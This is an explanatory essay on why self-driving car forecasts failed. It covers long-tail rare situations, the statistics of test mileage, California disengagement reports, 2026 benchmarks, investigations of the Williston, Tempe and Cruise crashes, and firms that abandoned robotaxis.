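Forecasters with a motive to exaggerate may still have been sincere. One way to check is to see whether people with nothing to sell made the same mistake. A computer scientist who writes at Computational Complexity admits that in 2014 he expected self-driving cars to be commonplace by 2020. The Crooked Timber blogger says his own optimistic predictions proved wrong, mostly because of delays after a few well-publicised deaths. Both may have picked up their optimism from the companies, but they had no reason to pretend.

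Two things Google's team did out of public view also suggest that it was not just putting on a show for investors. Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not* (2015) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Astro Teller, who ran the company's research laboratory, said that in autumn 2012 the team thought it had finished. The team lent its highway system to colleagues, then dropped the product when those colleagues stopped watching the road.

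Tesla's October 2016 video, which didn't mention the failed runs, looks much more like promotion. Musk's forecasts are harder to classify. He may have believed each date when he gave it, but he kept giving dates with the same confidence after several had passed.

Google's 2012 mistake is the most useful case for weighing the explanations because the team had all of its own failure data. The team did not assume that a car that had driven Highway 1 could drive everywhere. It could tell from its logs how often the car failed, but not how commuters would behave once they trusted it. Three years later, Urmson had far more data, but his date for selling the car was still much too early.

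A company can use failure data to measure how often its car goes wrong today. To forecast a date, it must also judge how hard the remaining failures will be to fix and how quickly the fixes will come (premises 3 and 4). Insiders had no special knowledge of either. This is probably the main reason the companies set bad dates, and the planning fallacy describes it better than Brooks's or Dreyfus's diagnosis does. Confusing performance with competence matters more as an explanation for the public, who saw little besides the good drives.

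Incentives explain only why the early dates were the ones publicised. An engineer who privately thinks full autonomy will take "somewhere between five and twenty-five years" has made no great error, but a chief executive cannot present so wide a range. Competition for money and attention favoured whoever was willing to name the early end, which the press then reported as the expected date.

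## Why can a car do 99% of the driving and still be far from driverless?

A car's share of the driving is a poor guide to how close it is to being driverless. Delphi's Audi did 99% of the trip from San Francisco to New York in 2015. Suppose a car needs a person's help once every 100 miles. Most takeovers will only save time, but if one in a hundred prevents a crash, the car would crash about once every 10,000 miles on its own. American drivers have one reported crash per 526,000 miles, so this car would crash about 50 times as often.

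Some of a car's remaining failures share a cause, so a single repair removes them all. Many others come from the long tail, the large number of kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. The name comes from a graph that ranks situations by frequency. The curve starts high, with common situations such as following another car, then drops and stays close to zero for a long way.

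### Road works

A driver may pass road works every week and hardly ever see the same arrangement twice. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, chose them as a test case because they combine several kinds of rarity. They contain unusual objects, such as barrels, arrow boards and construction vehicles, and temporary signs with unpredictable wording. (One sign in the researchers' examples announces that a Burger King is closed during construction.)

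The layout of road works doesn't match the car's stored map. Cones may send drivers across a double yellow line into a lane that normally carries oncoming traffic, and a program that relies on the map will then treat the only legal path as forbidden. Workers also direct traffic with paddles that read "stop" on one side and "slow" on the other, and police officers wave cars through by hand.

Some of the hardest cases contain only familiar things. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, compares two scenes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In the first, the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. In the second, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker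 turns the sign round. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include a worker holding a stop sign.

Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

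People do not handle road works perfectly either. According to figures that Ghosh and colleagues cite, 898 people died in American construction and maintenance zones in 2023.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

Ghosh and colleagues built their test from dashcam videos of people driving through road works in 17 American cities. Their software reconstructed each scene in three dimensions and placed it on a public map, so a driving program could take over the car in simulation for 15 seconds. They kept the 2,201 scenes in which a replay of the human driver's path scored above 90 out of 100.

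The best program, which combined a neural network with hand-written safety rules, scored 57.5. A purely rule-based program scored 53.0, and three that had learned only from examples scored between 17.7 and 32.7. All of them received the true position of every object, so none of these failures came from errors in detecting objects. The main problem was that the programs could not follow the cones into a different lane. The rule-based program rarely hit anything, but it made little progress. Other traffic mattered less, because the best score rose only to 62.2 when the researchers removed every moving vehicle and pedestrian.

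These were research programs trained on ordinary driving in four cities, and nobody knows how well their scores predict performance on real roads. The results are good evidence that skill at ordinary driving does not automatically carry over to road works, but they provide little information about the best commercial robotaxis.

The second benchmark, *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the driverless-car company Motional. It uses 20,000 clips, each 20 seconds long, from Motional's driving logs. A clip qualified only if something unusual had made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes.

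General knowledge was of limited use. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no special training on the clips, correctly answered 54.9% of multiple-choice questions about driving decisions and gave correct coordinates for objects only 2.4% of the time. A much smaller model trained on the clips scored 74.4% on the questions and 52.2% on the coordinates. But even the trained models almost never predicted an object's path over the next five seconds to within a metre.

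Huang and colleagues also had programs plan the car's own path. Their best one scored 73.09 out of 100, and an existing driving model with no training on these clips scored 50.45. In a separate trial, a version that wrote out its reasoning before acting did no better than one that did not. It took 1.7 seconds per decision, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 50 metres, while the other version took 0.2 seconds.

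### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, calculated how much test driving it would take to show that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. They begin with a car that has a probability F of failing in any given mile. Its reliability, R, is the chance that it gets through a mile without failing, so R = 1 − F. If the miles are independent, its chance of getting through n miles without failing is Rⁿ.

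A bad car can have a lucky run. The test therefore has to be long enough that a car exactly as bad as the benchmark would be unlikely to pass it. For 95% confidence, such a car should have only a 5% chance. If C is the confidence level, this means that Rⁿ = 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of miles:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

When failures are rare, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so at 95% confidence the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3 ÷ F. To show that a car fails less than once every 1,000 miles, you have to drive it about 3,000 miles without a failure.

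In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads per 100 million miles driven. By the formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case, in which the car never kills anyone. If it sometimes does, the testers have to estimate its rate by counting deaths. A count of x random events has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 ÷ √x, as a fraction of the count. They need (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths to get the margin down to 20%. Nobody would approve a test in which 96 people were expected to die, and at the human rate it would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Showing reliably that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles.

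Measuring the rate of less serious events takes much less driving. It would take 1.6 million crash-free miles to show, with 95% confidence, that a car matches the human rate of reported crashes. But a better car's crash rate takes longer to measure, because the car crashes less often. By the end of 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, most too minor to report. Kalra and Paddock write that Virginia Tech researchers who studied this record found signs that the cars might have fewer minor crashes than people, but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

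Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove a car's safety by test driving before they release it. But a commercial fleet could cover the miles much faster. Waymo had about 1,800 cars in August 2025, which would cover 275 million miles in about eight months if they drove around the clock at 25 mph. The public would be sharing the road with them while the evidence came in. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot schemes, and rules that regulators would revise as they learned more.

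### What the demonstrations could rule out

Solving the same formula for the failure rate gives the highest rate consistent with a run without failures. At 95% confidence, it is about three failures per run of that length.

| Demonstration | Miles | What counts as a failure | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley in the desert, 2005 | 132 | Anything that ends the run | Above one per 44 miles |
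| Delphi's Audi, 2015 | 3,400 | A human takeover | Above one per 1,100 miles |
| Google's cars, to August 2012 | 300,000 | A crash | Above one per 100,000 miles |

Even the last of these bounds is five times the human rate of one reported crash per 526,000 miles. The cars may have crashed far less often than the bounds allow, but the runs were too short to show it.

The bounds are also generous to the cars. Stanley was the fastest of 23 robots, but the formula is strictly valid only for a robot you picked before the race. On Delphi's trip, a person took over at least twice.

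More seriously, safety drivers prevented crashes during Google's 300,000 miles, so the bound applies to the car and driver together. Templeton's *Google releases detailed intervention rates* recounts that in 2015, after three more years of development, Google estimated from simulations that its cars would still have hit something once every 74,000 miles without their drivers. In 2012, the car alone would therefore almost certainly have failed the test that the car and driver passed together.

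The strength of Google's record also depends on the crash rate assumed for human drivers. Bryant Walker Smith's calculation in 2012 implied that people crash about once every 157,000 miles. At that rate, a car no better than a person had only a 15% chance of driving 300,000 miles without a crash, so Google's record is fairly impressive. At Kalra and Paddock's rate for reported crashes, the chance is 57%, and the record is nearly worthless as evidence that the car drives better than a person. Their estimate that includes unreported crashes, one per 262,000 miles, gives a 32% chance.

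### Why each further gain costs more driving

The calculations so far assume that the car does not change, but engineers repair the failures they find. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how slowly these repairs can improve the car.

Suppose the car meets one situation every mile. The second most common situation turns up a quarter as often as the most common one, the third a ninth as often, and the k-th 1/k² as often. The car mishandles each situation the first time it meets it, and the engineers then fix the problem permanently.

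After n miles, the car can expect to have met the k-th situation roughly n/k² times, which is more than once if k is less than √n. It has probably met those situations, so the ones it has not met are roughly those ranked beyond √n. Their frequencies add up to about 1/√n, because the sum of 1/k² from some large number K onwards is about 1/K. A more exact calculation gives 0.69/√n.

| Share of miles without a surprise | Miles of driving needed |
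|---|---|
| 99% | 4,800 |
| 99.9% | 480,000 |
| 99.99% | 48 million |
| 99.999% | 4.8 billion |

To make surprises ten times rarer, the company has to drive a hundred times as far. It gets to 99% in the time that a few cars need for a week or two of testing, and at that point the project might look nearly finished. For the car to meet surprises as rarely as American drivers have reported crashes, the company would have to drive about 130 billion miles. (That target is too strict, since most surprises do not end in a crash.)

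The result depends heavily on how quickly the frequencies fall. If the k-th situation turned up 1/k³ as often as the first, a tenfold gain would take only about 32 times the driving. If the frequencies fell more slowly, as 1/k to the power of 1.5, it would take a thousand times the driving. The model is also too pessimistic because it leaves out how one fix can help with situations the car has never encountered.

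In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) makes a related argument with two imaginary cars. Both encounter an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and both drive a billion test miles.

The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which happens once every 100 million miles. During the test, it encounters each kind about ten times. With luck, the engineers fix them all, and the car is then safe.

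The second car faces 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which happens once every 100 billion miles. In a billion miles of testing, it meets only about 1% of them. After the engineers have fixed those, it still goes only 1.01 million miles between surprises, up from one million.

The two cars have the same failure rate at the start of the test, so a forecaster could not tell from failures per mile which one a company had built. A better clue is whether the failures repeat. If engineers keep seeing the same ten problems, they can expect fast progress, but if nearly every failure is new, there are probably many more to come.

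In the toy model, progress gets steadily harder, while Koopman's second car hardly improves. Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if real surprises are distributed like the second car's, the usual cycle of driving, failing and fixing may not be enough. He did not claim to have measured the distribution, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail" on his slide about the real world.

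The list of rare situations also keeps growing. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the parts supplier Bosch, gives the example of electric scooters. Many older sets of training images contain none, so a program trained on them would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, although the rider moves much faster.

### The curse of rarity

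Rare situations are hard to find and hard to learn from. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) explains the difficulty of learning from them in terms of how a neural network trains.

Training changes the network's internal settings in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates a correction to the settings from each one, and applies the average. Liu and Feng suppose that only a small share of the examples, ρ, involve danger. The corrections from all the other examples average out to zero as far as safety is concerned, but they vary from one example to the next and do not cancel exactly in any real batch. The noise that remains can easily outweigh the corrections from the few dangerous examples.

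They compare two ways of estimating the right correction. The first uses every example. The second sets the corrections from ordinary driving to zero and keeps only those from dangerous moments. Both give the right answer on average, but the first is much noisier:

σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ÷ ρ

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of a single example's contribution under the first and second methods. If one example in a million is dangerous, the first method has at least a million times the variance of the second, so training would require at least a million times as many examples per step to get an equally steady estimate.

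The formula rests on the assumption that corrections from ordinary driving are as large, on average, as those from dangerous moments. Liu and Feng think this is realistic at the start of training, when the network's settings are random. It is less convincing later, because once the network handles ordinary driving well, more of the same should produce only small corrections. The factor of a million is therefore probably too high for most of the training, though the network still learns little about danger from ordinary driving.

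One remedy is to train the network only on dangerous moments, which someone must first find. These must include near misses as well as crashes, because the network has to learn what gets a car out of trouble as well as what fails. Even a recording of a crash may consist mostly of uneventful driving before another vehicle swerves, and that part is no more useful than any other uneventful driving.

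The curse of rarity also helps explain why a company can record a huge number of miles and still have a car that handles road works badly. Another million miles of ordinary freeway driving would add very little information about traffic cones.

### What California's disengagement reports measured

For about a decade, the main public figures on self-driving progress came from the disengagement reports that companies filed in California. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* lists the first set, for October 2014 to November 2015. Google reported 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. Volkswagen had one every 57 miles and Nissan one every 14, while Bosch and Mercedes-Benz each had one about every mile and a half. Tesla reported zero disengagements and did not say how far its cars had driven.

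The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) warns that these reports are not designed for comparing companies. They are also a poor way to compare one company's results across filings. Delphi had one disengagement every 41 miles in the first set of reports and one every 18 miles in another filing, but this does not necessarily mean that its cars had become worse.

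Google's figures seemed to show a more reliable trend because its cars drove much farther than anyone else's. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that in the next period its cars, by then under the name Waymo, had 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles, about four times as far as the year before.

The fourfold yearly improvement in Waymo's disengagement rate did not last. At that pace, its cars would have gone 526,000 miles between disengagements by around the start of 2020, when many of the forecasts fell due. That projection might even have seemed cautious, since most disengagements do not prevent a crash. By the time of the 2021 reports, the distance would have been about five million miles. Based on those reports, Liu and Feng put the rate for existing autonomous vehicles at around one disengagement per 50,000 miles.

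The trend combined different kinds of failure and so hid an increase in one of them. Google's first report separated cases in which the technology had failed from those in which the driver had taken over for safety. Over the reporting period, the distance between technology failures rose from about 785 miles to about 5,300. But safety takeovers were becoming more frequent, and *Google releases detailed intervention rates* notes that 29 of the 69 came in the last five months. Google was quickly reducing its technical faults, which are probably easier to fix, but not the situations that worried its drivers.

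The results also came from a small area. According to Waymo, the vast majority of its 635,868 miles were on suburban streets in and around Mountain View, where the company is based. Cars that drive around the same suburb every day will encounter most of the situations that arise there, and their disengagements will fall. That fall is much weaker evidence of how they would perform in San Francisco or in snow. Urmson suggested that the rate of simulated collisions might not keep falling as Google tested its cars in harder places.

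According to Electrek, Google said it was not trying to minimise disengagements, since they helped it find things to improve. A company that moves its cars to a harder district will report worse figures even though it is learning faster, while a company that wants good publicity can improve its figures by keeping its cars on easy roads.

In these figures, disengagements became rarer much faster than the toy model predicts. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in total by the end of 2015 and 2.3 million by November 2016. From that mileage, the model predicts that the distance between disengagements would grow by a factor of 1.3, but it grew by a factor of about four. Engineers evidently did much more than fix one situation at a time, for example by improving software that the car uses everywhere. A forecaster cannot assume that this kind of progress will continue once the faults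 that affect many situations are gone.

As companies moved from testing to commercial service, disengagement reports covered less of the most important driving. The companies' cars drove more than nine million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, but the DMV did not require disengagement reports for cars in commercial service, so the reports left out the most advanced driverless operations.

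The California DMV changed its rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly (2026). Companies must now report when a driverless car gets stuck on the road, whether the car is in service or in testing. Counting these stoppages is a better measure for a car with nobody at the wheel, since such a car often fails by stopping. The DMV (2026) set 26 August as the start of monthly reporting, so there is not yet enough data for a trend.

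### Simulation

Developers can create rare events in a simulator instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. But plain simulation has the same problem as test driving. If an accident happens in one run in a million, a developer needs about 25 million runs to estimate its probability with a typical error of 20%.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to make dangerous simulated runs more common. The program simulates ordinary traffic, picks out the runs that came closest to a collision, changes the traffic so that similar runs happen more often, and repeats the process several times. It then corrects for the distortion by giving less weight to runs that would be unlikely in ordinary traffic. On a simulated highway, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

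Simulators can also run faster than real time and on many processors at once. O'Kelly and colleagues report that their system works 10 to 300 times as fast as road testing for each processor it uses. If this held for fatal crashes, a developer with 1,000 processors could do Kalra and Paddock's 400 years of driving by a hundred cars in between seven weeks and four years.

This kind of simulation mostly solves the problem of distance, but the results are only as good as the simulated traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues trained theirs on recordings of highway driving. The program would never produce a worker with a hand-held stop sign unless somebody had put one in, however many times it ran. Koopman likewise objects that simulation only tests things you have thought of. Liu and Feng add that most methods of this kind can handle only short scenes with a few other road users. Simulation is therefore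 very useful for testing known dangers, but it is much weaker evidence that no unknown ones remain.

### Collecting the right data

A company can also look for rare situations on purpose instead of collecting more miles at random. The 2026 benchmarks suggest this works. When Huang and colleagues limited road works to 20% of their training clips, their best program's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. The limit also left them with fewer clips overall, so they cannot say how much of the fall came from the missing road works.

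Ghosh and colleagues trained their weakest program on road works from more and more cities. Training on even one city helped, and training on all 17 raised the program's score from 17.7 to about 24, which was still far below the rule-based program's. Dashcams are a promising source of such data, because ordinary drivers cover many more places than test fleets do and tend to upload videos of unusual events.

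More training examples do not always fix the problem. Koopman cites a 2026 case in which a school district tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the failure is related to systems that use one large network for everything from reading the cameras to steering. Engineers can get sophisticated behaviour out of such a network fairly easily, but if it learns an incorrect behaviour, it can be hard to work out which examples would correct it.

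### Making the task smaller

Narrowing the operating domain did more than any other response to make robotaxis possible. A company that keeps its cars out of snow does not need to train them to handle it. Its cars also meet the remaining situations more often, which makes each test mile more useful. The company is trying to make the second of Koopman's two imaginary cars more like the first.

A company can limit its car to a domain, a set of roads and conditions, but it cannot anticipate every situation the car will meet there. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a domain is only a rough description in words, and that nobody can list everything it contains. "City streets in dry weather" rules out blizzards, but it still includes road works, school buses and police officers. Ghosh and colleagues likewise describe the situations within any fixed domain as heavy-tailed. Every time the company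 adds a city or a type of road, it also adds new situations.

Companies use remote assistance for much of what their cars cannot yet handle alone. Koopman regards this as an admission that they cannot train their cars for every edge case. Remote assistance makes the task much easier, because the car no longer has to resolve every surprise by itself. But the car must still detect that it needs help, early enough for a person to understand the scene and respond. Koopman considers this a huge technical challenge, because software that has learned from examples tends to be overconfident in just the situations its training left out.

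## What happened when companies tried to remove the human driver?

A company that wants to remove the driver usually spends years relying on one to catch its system's mistakes. Two fatal crashes, in 2016 and 2018, showed how badly this can fail. In a third crash, in 2023, nobody was in the car to catch the mistake. Investigators reconstructed all three almost second by second.

### Williston, 2016: a truck across the highway

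On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling east near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath it, tearing off the roof and killing him. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

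The car's data contain no sign that the system detected the truck. Autopilot did not slow down, and neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency brakes came on. Tesla had designed both to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera could not identify an object, the car would brake only if the radar detected it too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their automatic brakes, and none had designed them to stop for crossing traffic.

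Brown could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck, but he neither braked nor steered. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times, and he always touched the wheel before the warnings went beyond the first chime, which was all the system checked for. The NTSB called this check a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The investigators could not establish why he was not looking.

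Trucks often turn across ordinary highways but almost never across freeways with entrance and exit ramps, where Tesla's manual recommended using Autopilot. But the software let drivers use it on any road with adequate lane markings, so the limits on where it should be used existed mainly in the manual. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the system "gave far too much leeway to the driver to divert his attention", Good Morning America reported.

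The two federal agencies reached different conclusions from the same facts. NHTSA closed an inquiry covering about 44,000 Teslas without finding a defect, because the systems had performed as designed. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's overreliance on the automation, and said the design had contributed by letting him disengage for so long. The NTSB's approach is more useful for judging whether a system is safe, since a car can work as designed and still require more attention than people give it.

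After the crash, Tesla made the warnings come sooner and locked drivers out of automatic steering after three warnings. It still did not restrict Autopilot to the recommended roads. In 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, another Tesla drove under a crossing trailer, which tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. The NTSB gave almost the same causes as before, but this time it explicitly cited Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could operate.

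### Tempe, 2018: a woman with a bicycle

Uber's test cars each had a paid, trained safety driver. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars, a modified Volvo, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

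| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
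| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her when she was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But the software predicted her movements incorrectly. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it assumed that she would travel along the traffic lane, but she was walking steadily across it.

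Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never recognised her as one.

The software planned to steer around her to the right when she was 1.5 seconds from impact, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far across for that. The car could then only brake hard, which Uber had restricted because it was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking at more than 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, the software did nothing for one second. This delay gave it time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to act, although no alarm alerted the driver. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether.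 It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. If it had braked at 0.71 g from the moment it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph. (This rough calculation ignores the time the brakes need to build up force, so the real speed would have been higher.)

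The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off in autonomous mode, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but in an independent British test on a closed course, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

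The safety driver was meant to make up for these shortcomings. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the collision.

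The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but Uber's management had made that inattention more likely. Until the previous autumn, each car had carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver, using a tablet, so that the company could run more cars. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the videos, even though occasional checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in under a year.

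Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. The unusual part was the combination of a pedestrian who looked partly like a bicycle, software that kept changing how it classified the pedestrian, and a driver who was looking down at the time.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, or 560,000 miles if each trip covered the whole 11.2-mile loop. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, driving that far without a death rules out only death rates above one per 187,000 miles, about 500 times the human rate.

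Uber fixed the failure fairly easily once it knew about it. Its engineers changed the software to keep an object's history when the classification changed and to account for jaywalking, and they removed the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation of the crash, software from six months after the crash classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

### Why people stop watching

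The safety driver in Tempe broke a clear rule but was not solely to blame for the crash. The NTSB cites research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring showing that people are consistently poor at watching an automated system for failures. They are worse when failures are rare, because they learn from long experience to expect that nothing will happen. Google had abandoned its highway product for this reason years earlier.

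Improving a system can therefore make it more dangerous. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its wary driver misses one mistake in 100, so it crashes every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the car's mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and misses one in five, the car will crash every 50,000 miles. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often real drivers miss mistakes, so improvements may usually help. But a developer can't tell whether an improvement makes the car safer by measuring the software alone.

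When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it took several steps to keep the people in its cars alert. It put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. These precautions are sensible for a test but unworkable for a taxi business, because paying two people to sit in each car costs more than paying one person to drive it.

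Removing the driver solves the problem of inattention, but it also leaves nobody in the car to step in when the software makes one of its rare mistakes.

### San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian under the car

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, had been charging for driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car ran over her. The car stopped briefly, then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

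The most detailed account comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed them with a state regulator. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the public version of its report has large redactions.

Exponent did not think the first impact was the car's fault, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. The car tracked both her and the Nissan correctly but did not predict that either would enter its lane. She landed in front of it less than a second before it hit her. It began to brake about a quarter of a second before impact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

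A human driver would then have known that he had hit something, and would have stayed put. The Cruise software detected a collision but got its location wrong. The woman was lying so low that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It was programmed to pull over to the edge of the road after a side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

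The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had no room to pull over further. But the stored map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software looked for a better place to stop. The car reached 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the other wheels, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

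The car dragged her while pulling over, which was its procedure for making itself safe. Pulling over after a minor collision is normally good behaviour because it clears the road, but choosing how and where to stop is a driving decision, and like any other it can go wrong in rare situations.

Cruise's remote assistance staff did not prevent the dragging either. According to notes from later interviews, one remote worker could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw the car already pulling over. Less than nine seconds passed between the car's first contact with her and its final stop.

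Cruise said this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. It recalled the software on 950 cars in November. According to the recall notice quoted by NHTSA, a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was. As in Tempe, the company fixed the problem quickly but discovered it only after somebody was badly hurt.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise might have survived the crash if it had been open about it. By the next morning, more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise representatives met officials from the city, NHTSA and the California DMV that day and decided to let a video "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections had probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud in those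 meetings. Reporters got a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit her.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that wrongly blamed the company for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. In correcting those reports, they told only the part of the story that cleared the company.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, complaining that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators. That finding deserves some caution, because the firm did not interview the regulators and could not conclusively determine which video the DMV had seen. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also points out that both GM and Cruise were clients of the firm, and that the report does not cover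 GM's internal discussions.

Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Many other leaders lost their jobs, and the company then cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024). GM was already reducing its spending on Cruise by January 2024, Fortune (2024) reported.

### The companies that gave up

By then several of Cruise's rivals had left the field, and they mostly gave money as the reason.

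Uber closed its Tempe operation two months after the crash there. When it resumed testing, at first it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. In December 2020 it agreed to trade its self-driving unit for shares in the start-up Aurora, in which it also invested $400 million as part of the deal. Uber wanted to concentrate on rides and deliveries and become profitable.

In April 2021, Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million. John Zimmer had expected autonomous cars to provide most of Lyft's rides by that year. Lyft told investors that the sale would save about $100 million a year and help it reach a profit sooner.

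Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. Argo had started running test cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin that May, so its technology was still advancing. But Ford said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off, and that it would not necessarily have to develop the technology itself. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and shifted its effort to driver assistance.

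GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It too moved the work into driver assistance for private cars.

These explanations are believable, though a company has little reason to say that its technology isn't good enough. The financial and technical causes are also hard to separate. A system that still needs years of work on rare situations will cost a lot before it earns anything, and the pandemic and rising interest rates made investors less willing to wait. Moving to driver assistance brought Ford and GM revenue much sooner because the customer supervises the system, but it also brought back the problem of keeping the customer's attention.

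### How Waymo took the driver out

Waymo introduced driverless public service gradually. In April 2017 it invited members of the public in the Phoenix area to try its cars, with a test driver at the wheel. That November it announced that it had begun testing some cars in the suburb of Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat. In December 2018 it launched Waymo One, a paid service initially for a few hundred people who had taken part in the trials, with safety drivers still in the cars. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the general public in part of greater Phoenix.

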